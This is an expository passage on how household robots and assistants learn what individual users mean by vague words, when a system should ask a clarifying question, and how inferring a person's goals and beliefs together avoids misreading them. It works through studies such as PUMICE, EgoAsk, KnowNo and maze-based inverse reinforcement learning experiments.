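When two people share a robot, a correction that helps one may hurt the other. Suppose one user puts a word's boundary at 42° and the other puts it at 50°. If the robot pools their examples, its boundary will settle at about 46°, and it will mislabel 13% of the objects between 30° and 60° for each user. A boundary at 42° would produce no errors for the first user and 27% for the second, which also averages 13%, so the compromise divides the errors more evenly but doesn't reduce them. If the robot instead gives most weight to the latest correction, its boundary will move back and forth, and each user will find that the other's corrections have undone their own.

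Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, propose a model of human conversation that avoids this. It keeps a separate estimate of what each partner means, and a shared estimate of what people in general mean. The model starts from the shared estimate with every new partner, and gradually updates that estimate as it learns about each one.

People seem to do something similar. The paper describes a 1992 experiment in which speakers developed short names for pictures over six rounds with one partner, then went back to long descriptions when a new partner took over. In a later study, groups of eight people drew pictures for each other in changing pairs. At first they started afresh with each partner, but after several partners their opening drawings began to look like the ones they had already settled on. The study had only four groups, so it is weak evidence of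 how fast this change happens.

For a household robot, the shared estimate would allow for local habits. Suppose the robot's makers expect a household's average boundary to differ from the national 42° by about 3°, and the people within it to differ from each other by about 5°. If the first two members both have boundaries at 50°, the robot's estimate for the third should be about 45.3°. This is less than halfway from 42° to 50° because two people might share an unusual boundary by chance.

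The model also gives older readings less weight, so that an early misunderstanding doesn't distort the estimate forever. If each reading counts 80% as much as the one after it, a reading from five turns earlier counts about a third as much as the latest. But at that rate, all the readings together never count for more than five fresh ones, while the prior keeps its full weight. The estimate for the user at 50° therefore settles at about 49.1° instead of reaching 50°, however long they use the robot.

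Separate estimates help only if the robot knows who is speaking. If it mistakes one user for the other, it will apply the wrong boundary and then adjust that boundary using the wrong person's examples. Separate estimates also don't settle what to do when an instruction depends on what both people mean by a word. The user who calls the mustard block yellow might tell the robot to put the yellow blocks in a box so that the other user, who calls it orange, can find them. The robot could work out what each of them means and still have to ask where to put that block.

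## A phone assistant that asked what "cold" means

A system can also ask users where they draw a boundary. PUMICE, a phone assistant, did this for vague conditions such as "cold" weather or "heavy" traffic. Its designers first checked how often people use such conditions when they give instructions (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019, *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*).

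They recruited 58 people online and showed each of them an everyday task in pictures, with little text to avoid suggesting any wording. The assistant's action depended on a condition, such as the time of day. Among people who saw only the task, 33% gave an unclear condition, such as "if it is daytime", even though their training example contained a clear one. Other participants also saw an app screen with an arrow pointing to the relevant value. Only 9% of them gave an unclear condition, and the rest gave conditions such as "before 7 pm".

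Li and colleagues excluded 19% of the responses for poor quality. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent about eight people and two people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, people seem to be able to name a cutoff more easily when they are looking at the scale. However, someone looking at a clock may pick a round number that doesn't match how they normally use "daytime".

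### "How do I tell whether it's hot?"

Li and colleagues' main example uses the word "hot". A user says, "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino." PUMICE has no information about weather or coffee, but it can infer from the grammar that "it's hot" must be either true or false. It asks how to tell whether it's hot, and the user answers that it's hot above 85°F (29°C). PUMICE can make that comparison but can't find the temperature, so it asks about that too. The user opens a weather app, where PUMICE highlights everything on the screen it could compare with 85°F, and the user selects the current reading. PUMICE saves the definition and the steps for finding the reading.

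PUMICE then asks how to order the drink, which the user demonstrates in a coffee chain's app, and what to do if the weather isn't hot. If the user answers, "Order a cup of Hot Latte," they will get a hot latte even when it's 84°F outside, which may not be what they had in mind. Someone who wants hot coffee only in cold weather would have to define "cold" separately, because PUMICE can't connect a word with its opposite.

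If the user later says, "if the oven is hot, start the cook timer", PUMICE asks whether "hot" means the same as it did for the coffee, rather than automatically applying the saved definition. The user can keep the definition, change only the threshold, or also change where the reading comes from. For the oven, the user might set the threshold at 400°F and show PUMICE where to find the temperature in the oven's app.

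Anyone can read and correct a definition like this, but it allows only one comparison. If a user decides what counts as "hot" by humidity as well as temperature, PUMICE can't represent that meaning.

### Ten people and four tasks

Li and colleagues tested PUMICE with ten people aged 19 to 35, six of them students. After a five-minute tutorial, each participant successfully taught it four tasks. They needed 19 to 25 minutes in total, and people without programming experience took only about a minute longer on average than programmers. One participant described a commute as "worse than 30 minutes". PUMICE first interpreted this as shorter than 30 minutes, but she corrected it. Participants rated PUMICE's ease of use 6.2 out of 7 on average.

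The test did not compare PUMICE with another system, and the tasks supplied some of the meanings. For example, participants had to teach PUMICE that a hotel room is "cheap" below $100, even if they disagreed. The results therefore show that people can teach a cutoff, but not that the cutoffs they would choose match how they use the words.

One participant said teaching PUMICE would take too long for a task he could do himself with five taps. Another thought it should "just know" how to check the weather. Language models have largely solved the second problem. PUMICE's parser was trained on 905 examples and handled pronouns and synonyms poorly, while a current model can interpret the whole instruction and suggest a sensible temperature for "hot".

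This also removes the reason PUMICE asked its question. PUMICE had no meaning for "hot" and could not continue without one, but a language model can write a working rule from average usage. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity, but otherwise rarely asked for clarification. They asked even less after retrieving extra information. An assistant that has just looked up the forecast might therefore be less likely to ask which temperatures its user considers hot, even though the forecast doesn't include that information.

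### Questions about "around"

Most people would find it harder to define "around" than to name a temperature. In *Multimodal Interactive Learning of Primitive Actions*, Do, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2018) propose that the user demonstrate such a word and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. In their example, a person asks an on-screen character to move a red block around a green block. The character asks what "around" means, and the person slides the red block clockwise around the green one. The character then asks whether the green block always stays still, whether the red block always moves, whether the blocks stay about the same distance apart, and whether the red block keeps going in the same direction around the green one. When the person has answered "yes" to all four questions, the character performs the action itself.

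The system bases its questions on patterns in simple measurements, such as whether two blocks are adjacent, close, far apart or very far apart. It scores each pattern by how often it held in the demonstrations and how specific it is. If the blocks were adjacent in 80% of the samples and close in the other 20%, "adjacent" scores 0.8 and "adjacent or close" scores 0.75, so the system asks about "adjacent" first. If the samples were evenly split, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.75, so the system would start with the broader pattern. If the user says yes to the narrower pattern, the system doesn't need to ask about the broader one.

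Such questions can separate a word's meaning from accidental features of the demonstration. The Edinburgh robot learned that a "cube" is about a certain size, and asking "is a cube always this big?" would have exposed the mistake. But the system has to ask about the right features. In the dialogue, it never asks whether the red block must finish where it started. People may disagree about that, since someone can walk "around" a table just to reach the other side. Do and colleagues described an ongoing project and reported no measurements of how well the questions worked.

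### "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks"

A user can also explain what was wrong after the system makes a mistake. Appelgren and Lascarides (2020), in *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback*, tested this with a simulated agent that had to stack ten coloured blocks into towers. The agent started without knowing any colour words or the stacking rules. When it broke a rule, a simulated teacher corrected it with a sentence such as "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks."

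That sentence has two possible meanings. Suppose the agent has just put block A on block B, and the teacher points to the tower to show where the mistake is. If the rule is that every red block needs a blue one beneath it, A must be red and B can't be blue. If the rule is that every blue block needs a red one on top, B must be blue and A can't be red. An agent that can recognise red can therefore work out the rule and whether B is blue. An agent that recognises neither colour asks whether A is red, and can work out the same things from the answer.

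The table shows the average number of mistakes over 50 building problems. One comparison agent learned nothing from one problem to the next. Another learned from the teacher's "no" and pointing but ignored the rest of the correction.

| Hidden rules | No learning between problems | "No" and pointing only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stacking rule and one limit on a colour | 200 | 75 | 15 |
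| Two stacking rules | 242 | 100 | 26 |
| Three stacking rules | 288 | 126 | 38 |

The explanation clearly helped much more than a bare "no". In another experiment, Appelgren and Lascarides had the agent treat the teacher's silence as approval. With three stacking rules, this reduced its mistakes from 38.3 to 35.5.

Both results depend on a teacher who notices every mistake immediately and is never wrong. A real user in another room won't object when the robot puts a mustard block in the box for yellow ones, and a robot that takes silence as approval will become more confident in its mistake. *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (2021), by the same researchers, reports that an agent could still learn its task from a teacher who made mistakes. *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024) combines corrections with questions about concepts that are new to the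 robot.

### Smart glasses and a request for help with the laundry

More recent household systems ask questions while the user is busy with something else. In EgoAsk (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the user wears smart glasses that share their view with a robot. When an object such as a cup stays in view, the language model GPT-5 identifies personal information that could help the robot with future chores and removes anything the user has already explained. It scores each remaining item from 0 to 2 on two measures: how closely it relates to what the user is doing and how useful the answer would be. EgoAsk multiplies the two scores and asks about the item with the highest result. If the user is drinking from the cup, it might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

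Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home under three conditions. Participants decided for themselves what to teach, answered questions afterwards, or answered EgoAsk's questions as they worked. Burden ratings ran from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| Burden | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
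| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Interruption | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Overall workload | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Eleven participants ranked EgoAsk first, although it didn't reduce their overall workload. The evidence that it interrupted people more was weak. One participant would hardly have mentioned what an object was for or where it belonged without being asked. Another complained that the robot said "Okay, I've remembered it" without saying what it had remembered.

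The objects weren't the participants' own, and the study didn't test whether the robot could use the answers to fetch the right ones. EgoAsk asks about ownership, use and storage, not about which objects the user means by a word. If the user calls a wide cup a bowl, the system can learn who owns it and what the user drinks from it, but still label it a cup.

Another system, *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), learns from what users do and asks fewer questions. It uses a vision-language model to rate household tasks on 15 demands, such as reaching, bending and lifting. It compares the tasks a user does alone with those they give to the robot, and estimates how likely the user is to want help with a new task. It then multiplies this estimate by a score for how well the task fits the current situation.

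Aliasghari and Nejat tested PARAssist on the request "help me with the laundry", using videos of a user in three scenarios. If the user had asked for help with things on high shelves, PARAssist usually offered to take a piece of clothing off the top of the dryer. If they had avoided bending, it offered to pick up a sock, and if they had avoided heavy lifting, it offered to fetch the detergent. At least one of its top two suggestions was suitable in 9, 10 and 10 of the 10 trials for each scenario, respectively. Without the estimate of the user's preferences, neither suggestion involved reaching in 7 of the 10 high-shelf trials.

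These are good results for a staged test, but the researchers judged the suggestions themselves and haven't yet run a user study. Generating the options also took about a minute on average, so a short question would often have been quicker. PARAssist learns which chores a user wants help with, but it doesn't change the meanings of the words in the request.

### When a question is worth its cost

A robot that asked about every object would be unbearable, so it needs a rule for when to ask. Let $p$ be the chance that its best guess is wrong, $C$ the cost of that error and $q$ the cost of a question. If the answer always settles the matter, the robot should ask when

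$$pC > q$$

If fetching the wrong block wastes 30 seconds and answering a question takes 5, the robot should ask when the chance of error is above 5/30, or about 17%. Fetching the wrong medicine could do far more harm, so a much smaller chance of error would justify a question. If the answer itself has a chance $e$ of being wrong, asking prevents less harm, and the condition becomes $(p-e)C > q$.

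The hard part is estimating $p$. Suppose the robot has been told that people's boundaries between orange and yellow average 42° with a spread of 5° (the invented figures used earlier), but has no information about this user, whose boundary is at 50°. The user asks for "the yellow block", and there is only one block most people would call yellow.

| Hue of the block | People who would call it orange | Expected cost of fetching it | What the robot does | This user's word |
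|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43° | 42% | 12.6 seconds | Asks | orange |
| 45° | 27% | 8.2 seconds | Asks | orange |
| 47° (mustard) | 16% | 4.8 seconds | Fetches it | orange |
| 49° | 8% | 2.4 seconds | Fetches it | orange |
| 55° | 0.5% | 0.1 seconds | Fetches it | yellow |

The robot asks when many people disagree but not when only a few do. Fetching the mustard block is the right decision for users as a whole, because a question would inconvenience each of them slightly more than the error does on average. But the robot gets it wrong for this user every time, and its estimate of 16% doesn't show that.

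Even this robot has better information than most. The tests of pre-trained models showed that a classifier's confidence mostly reflects average usage and often stays high when people disagree. A robot that relied on that confidence might also fail to ask about the blocks at 43° and 45°.

Other systems avoid the calculation by asking what a word means only if the word is new to them. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2016) describes Rosie, a robot arm that asks for examples of any word it can't connect to a known concept. This works well for a robot that starts with an empty vocabulary, but a pre-trained robot already has a meaning for "yellow", so it would never ask what a user means by the word.

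### A guarantee for typical users

KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), gives a more formal answer. It has a language model list four possible plans, add a "none of these" option, and give each option a probability. To decide which plans to keep, it uses a *calibration set*, a collection of example scenes with known right answers.

Suppose there are 99 such scenes and the designer wants the robot to keep the right plan at least 85% of the time. For each scene, the method subtracts the right plan's probability from 1. It then sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 85th. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every plan with a probability of at least 0.2. When told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it might give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. It keeps both plans, so it asks which bowl the user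 means. If it keeps only one plan, it carries that plan out.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. With a target of completing 75% of the trials, it completed 74% and asked for help on 58% of the steps. Without help, it completed 38% of the trials. A simpler method succeeded about as often but asked for help on 72% of the steps.

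The mathematical guarantee holds however poor the language model's probabilities are, but it requires that people answer the robot's questions correctly and that new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration set. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of when robots should request help, also notes the second requirement for such guarantees. If other people labelled the calibration scenes, a user who calls mustard blocks orange violates that requirement.

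The guarantee can also hold while the assistant fails this user. If 95 out of 100 users get what they want 88% of the time and the other five get it only 28% of the time, the average is still 85%.

KnowNo may not receive the information it needs to detect the problem. Ren and colleagues say their guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. For this user, that assumption fails when the camera software labels the mustard block "yellow".

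*When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a version of the method that keeps its guarantee when new data differ from the calibration data by up to a set amount. A designer could use this to allow for unusual users, but would have to decide in advance how unusual they might be. A larger allowance would generally make the assistant ask everyone more questions.

Ren and colleagues suggest a robot could instead collect its calibration set at home, from the person it will work for. This would deal with the mismatch, but labelling 400 scenes took them an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. Calibration also changes only the threshold, not the probabilities. If the model gives "orange" a 5% chance for mustard blocks and the user often asks about them, the threshold may have to fall to 5%. The robot would then ask about many other things too, and would keep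 asking about mustard blocks because it hadn't learned what the user calls them.

A robot has more reason to ask if it will remember the answer. If the user will make 20 requests involving mustard blocks, never asking would lose 20 × 4.8, or about 95 seconds, on average, compared with 5 seconds for one question. The robot could use EgoAsk's approach and treat the boundary of "yellow" as a gap until this user has named a few blocks near it, however confident the classifier is. It should hold up the mustard block and ask what colour it is, because people seldom realise that their usage is unusual.

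## Telling what a person means from what a person wants

A robot can learn a good deal by watching its user. But if the user puts the yellow blocks in a box and leaves the mustard one on the table, the robot can't tell why from watching alone. The user may not call that block yellow, or may want to keep it out of the box.

Most research on this kind of problem deals with goals rather than words. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to score highly. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Ng and Russell, who argued in a 2000 paper that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what someone does in each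 situation.

A reward function also applies to new situations. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a machine that sees someone avoid spinach at home and can then predict what they will avoid in a restaurant. But these methods usually assume that the person sees the task as it is, apart from random mistakes. If someone waiting to cross a busy road has unknowingly stopped in a bike lane, an observer who assumes they know about the lane might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

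### Why Alice went to the fast food place

In a longer example, Alice wants a coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast food place, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who overlooks her mistake will think she prefers the fast food place.

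Rane and colleagues compare two inferences. The usual one asks only what the person wants:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R, T)\,P(R)$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, and $T$ describes how the task really works, including which buildings Alice can walk through. The other inference also asks how the person sees the task, written $\tilde T$:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T)$$

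An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Alice buys coffee in three parts of town. In one, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard behind an unlocked building and she chooses fast food. Assume that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and that all four rows of the table start out equally likely.

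| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The goal-only inference uses just the first two rows and gives a 90% probability that Alice prefers fast food. The joint inference uses all four rows and gives an 83% probability that she prefers the bakery. In the joint inference, the two fast food trips can count as weak evidence about her taste, because someone who thinks the bakery is out of reach would get fast food even if they preferred the bakery.

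To put an upper limit on the loss this mistake could cause, Rane and colleagues borrow a result from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a study of machines that learn from an expert in a different environment, such as a self-driving car that learns from someone driving another model. The limit grows with the largest reward at stake, with the largest gap between how the task works and how the person thinks it works, and with how much the distant future counts. The last factor matters most. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the multiplier is 90, and at 99% it is 9,900.

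Viano and colleagues show that the loss can reach this limit in some cases, but the limit is not very informative in a case like Alice's. If she mistakes an open passage for a solid wall, the gap is already as large as it can be. At 90%, the formula then allows a loss of 180 times the largest reward, although no two ways of acting can differ by more than 20 times that reward. The result shows that ignoring someone's view of a task can lead to a large loss, but not how large the loss usually is.

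### Mazes with hidden gaps

To test whether the error occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues turned the city into three small mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some large blue blocks. A few blocks had light blue notches that people could walk through. They simulated four walkers, who preferred either the pink or the yellow goal and either knew or didn't know about the notches.

The hard case was the walker who preferred pink but didn't know about the notches. This walker could reach pink in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The goal-only model inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred pink. In the other cases, the joint model did about as well as the goal-only model or better.

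Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. In the hard case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other cases. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with the goal-only model's.

Those correlations rest on only four cases, and the hard one accounts for most of the difference. The instructions also told participants that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that walkers always go to their favourite goal if they think they can reach it. So the study shows that most people can reason like the joint model after a strong hint, but not how often they would do so without one. Even with the hint, 30% gave the wrong answer.

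### Icy roads and a coffee cup

Robots face a more general version of this problem. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that a person demonstrates a task based on the features they care about, but the robot interprets the demonstration using its own. If the two sets of features differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward. Bobu, Peng and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found little work that addressed this mismatch directly.

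One of their requirements is that the robot's features contain enough information to reconstruct the person's features. A robot that stores only the label "yellow" for each block fails this test, because it can no longer distinguish a mustard block at 47° from a lemon-yellow one at 58°. If it also stores the hue, it can still learn later which hues the user means by "yellow".

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, applied the maze idea to driving. They first simulated a simple road and a driver who tended to ignore ice. To let a goal-only model explain this behaviour as a liking for ice, they added a reward for driving on certain patches. Even the best-fitting version drove more erratically than the original driver, sometimes never reached the goal, and largely avoided one of two patches that the driver had used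 about equally. The added reward therefore couldn't fully reproduce the effect of not noticing ice, which suggests that behaviour alone can sometimes show whether a driver likes ice or fails to notice it.

They then simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Their method estimated those habits fairly reliably from about 12 minutes of driving each. But the test involved no human drivers, and the method was given the simulated drivers' goals in advance. Banerjee and colleagues leave the harder problem that Alice poses, inferring goals and attention together, to future work.

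*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a study with real people in which a robot arm learns to carry a coffee cup from demonstrations. A person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time, so the robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person just wasn't thinking about it. In the paper's model, the person's movements depend on attention multiplied by importance. The product is zero whether the person gives no attention to an important laptop or full attention to an unimportant one, so the demonstrations look the same.

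Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, says which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real arm. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved its learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without guidance, the reward got worse by 0.018. Both effects are small. The researchers had also told the robot which feature to name and told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. The experiment shows that naming a feature draws people's attention to it, but not that the robot can recognise indifference.

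Another system, FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses the user's words to determine which features matter and demonstrations to determine how much they matter. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, extends it to other electronics, and removes an irrelevant bowl from the robot's features. FLEX did well in simulations and with corrections typed by 12 people, but the researchers chose the goals those people had to explain.

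FLEX's designers say it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences because it relies on the language model's common sense. It would probably have similar trouble with personal meanings. If a user told it to keep away from yellow mugs, the language model would write a rule for "yellow" based on average usage, and no number of demonstrations would change what that rule measures.

### The mustard block left on the table

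None of these studies tested whether a machine can separate what someone wants from what they mean by a word. Applying joint inference to words extends the work on mazes and driving, using the same arithmetic.

Suppose someone asks the user to box the yellow blocks while the robot watches. The user boxes all of them except the mustard one. The robot considers three explanations, with priors made up for this example. The prior for the first is a little above 16%, the share of people in the earlier example who would call a block at 47° orange.

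| Explanation | Prior | Chance of leaving the block out | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't call it yellow | 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 | 71% |
| The user calls it yellow but wants it left out | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | 18% |
| The user calls it yellow, wants it boxed and overlooked it | 0.75 | 4% | 0.03 | 11% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.28. A difference in meaning is the most likely explanation, even though the robot started out 80% sure that the user would call the block yellow.

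A system with a fixed vocabulary can't represent that explanation. It labels the block "yellow" and assumes that the user does too, so only the other two explanations remain. Their products are 0.05 and 0.03, so the system assigns a 63% probability to the user wanting the block left out.

More evidence of the same kind makes this worse. If the user leaves the block out again the next day, a second slip is very unlikely, so the fixed-vocabulary system becomes 98% confident that the user wants the block left out. After a third day, it is 99.9% confident. A system that considers all three explanations also rules out a slip, but it settles at 80% for a difference in meaning and 20% for a wish to leave the block out.

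The mistake is hard to notice because it does no harm until the user makes a different request. If the user asks again for the yellow blocks in the box, the fixed-vocabulary robot will leave the mustard one out, as the user wants.

| Request | What a user who calls mustard "orange" wants | What the fixed-vocabulary robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Put all the blocks away" | The mustard block in the box with the rest | Leaves it on the table |
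| "Box the orange blocks" | The mustard block in the box | Leaves it out |
| "Bring me a yellow mug" | A lemon-yellow mug | May bring a mustard-coloured one |

If the robot also generalises from the block to its colour, it may infer that the user dislikes mustard-coloured things and put the mustard cushion in a cupboard. The user would have no idea that this was connected to a box of blocks.

A system that attributed every surprise to word meanings would make the opposite mistake. Perhaps the user left the block out because a child was still playing with it. If the robot ignored that possibility, it would assign an 87% probability to a difference in meaning. It might then move its boundary for "yellow" and misinterpret requests it used to get right.

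### An observation that would settle it

Watching the user box yellow blocks again can't show whether they mean something different by "yellow" or just want to leave the mustard block out, because they would behave the same way in either case. The robot needs a task where the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as boxing the *orange* blocks. A user who calls the mustard block orange will almost always include it, while one who calls it yellow almost never will.

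With a 4% chance that the user overlooks the block and a 1% chance that they box it by mistake, seeing them put it in with the orange blocks would raise the probability of a difference in meaning from 71% to 99.6%. If they leave it out, that probability drops to 9%. The robot could then watch the user put all the blocks away. Someone who had overlooked the block would probably box it this time, while someone who wanted it out would leave it out again. Asking the user what colour the block is would be quicker, if they are there to answer.

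*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) used a similar idea for people's mistaken beliefs about how a game works. Its program first learned those beliefs from tasks with known goals, where any odd moves had to come from what people believed. It then used the learned beliefs to infer people's goals in new tasks. A household robot could likewise ask its user to sort blocks by colour when the user has no reason to keep any blocks back, then use the resulting colour boundary to interpret what the user does later.

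### What behaviour can't show

In the table of three explanations, a difference in meaning was four times as likely as a wish to leave the block out, both before and after the robot watched the user. The behaviour was equally likely under both explanations, so the 4 to 1 odds came entirely from the priors. If the user often sets favourite blocks aside and both priors are 0.20, the robot should consider the two explanations equally likely.

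In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. Someone who puts blocks in boxes all day might love tidiness, or might hate it and be consistently bad at getting what they want. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the goal and the planning gives an explanation that is about equally simple. An observer therefore needs assumptions beyond the behaviour itself to infer what the person wants.

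Inferring goals and beliefs together runs into the same difficulty. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, without a prior, a learner can't tell whether an outcome is rewarding or the person is too optimistic about reaching it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers desires, beliefs and goals from simulated paths. That model learned from examples that came with the right answers, and the paper doesn't claim that behaviour alone would have been enough.

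This is less discouraging for words than for goals in general. Researchers can measure how many people call a mustard-coloured block yellow, which gives a robot a reasonable prior for differences in meaning. Estimating how often people want to keep a block out of a box is harder.

The robot also needs a realistic estimate of how often people slip. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture how people's preferences lead to their behaviour, and they work out how wrong such a model can be before its conclusions fail. The mustard example is quite sensitive to the estimated chance of a slip. If the block were half hidden under a newspaper and the chance of overlooking it were 40% instead of 4%, a slip would become the most likely explanation, at 55%, and the probability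 of a difference in meaning would fall to 36%.

### Do shared concepts have to come first?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems have to share people's concepts before anyone can try to give them people's values. They give the example of a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one holding the same amount. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about how to do it. They also describe an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background. Telling such a system to protect wolves would do little to protect them, even if its designers cared about wolves.

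The mustard block supports this argument up to a point, since the fixed-vocabulary robot misunderstood what its user meant and so reached a false conclusion about what the user wanted. But the experimental evidence comes from the mazes, and the strongest objection is that the mazes test what people notice, not what they mean by a word. Alice is mistaken about a building, and would go to the bakery if someone told her the building was unlocked. The user who leaves the mustard block on the table may have seen it, and pointing it out wouldn't change anything.

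In the maze model, $\tilde T$ describes what a person expects to happen when they act. The user and the robot agree about what happens to a block when someone picks it up, so for them $\tilde T$ and $T$ are the same. The upper limit on the loss would then be zero, and the joint model would have nothing to infer beyond the goal. To handle the mustard block, a designer has to add the meaning of "yellow" as a separate unknown. The 2023 study therefore supports the general idea of considering more than one explanation for what someone does, but it isn't evidence that differences in word meaning cause large errors or that a machine can detect them. *Concept Alignment* argues from word meanings but reports no experiments of its own.

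"Before" is also too strong. The joint model in the mazes learned the walker's goal and view of the task at the same time, and sometimes the goal is known first, as in the 2018 study of game players. If a robot already knows that its user wants every yellow block in the box, it can learn something about what the user means by "yellow" from a block left on the table. *Concept Alignment* doesn't require identical concepts either. One person may think of a red apple and another of a green one, but their concepts are close enough for them to talk about apples.

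The argument is more convincing for words about values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives "helpful" as an example of a concept that can't be reduced to observable features, and warns that people's decisions may reveal too little about how such concepts work. With "yellow", a robot can measure the hue and look for the boundary between what the user calls yellow and what they don't. If a user rejects an assistant's "helpful" suggestion, the assistant may have no similar measurement to tell whether they mean something else by the word or just didn't want help.
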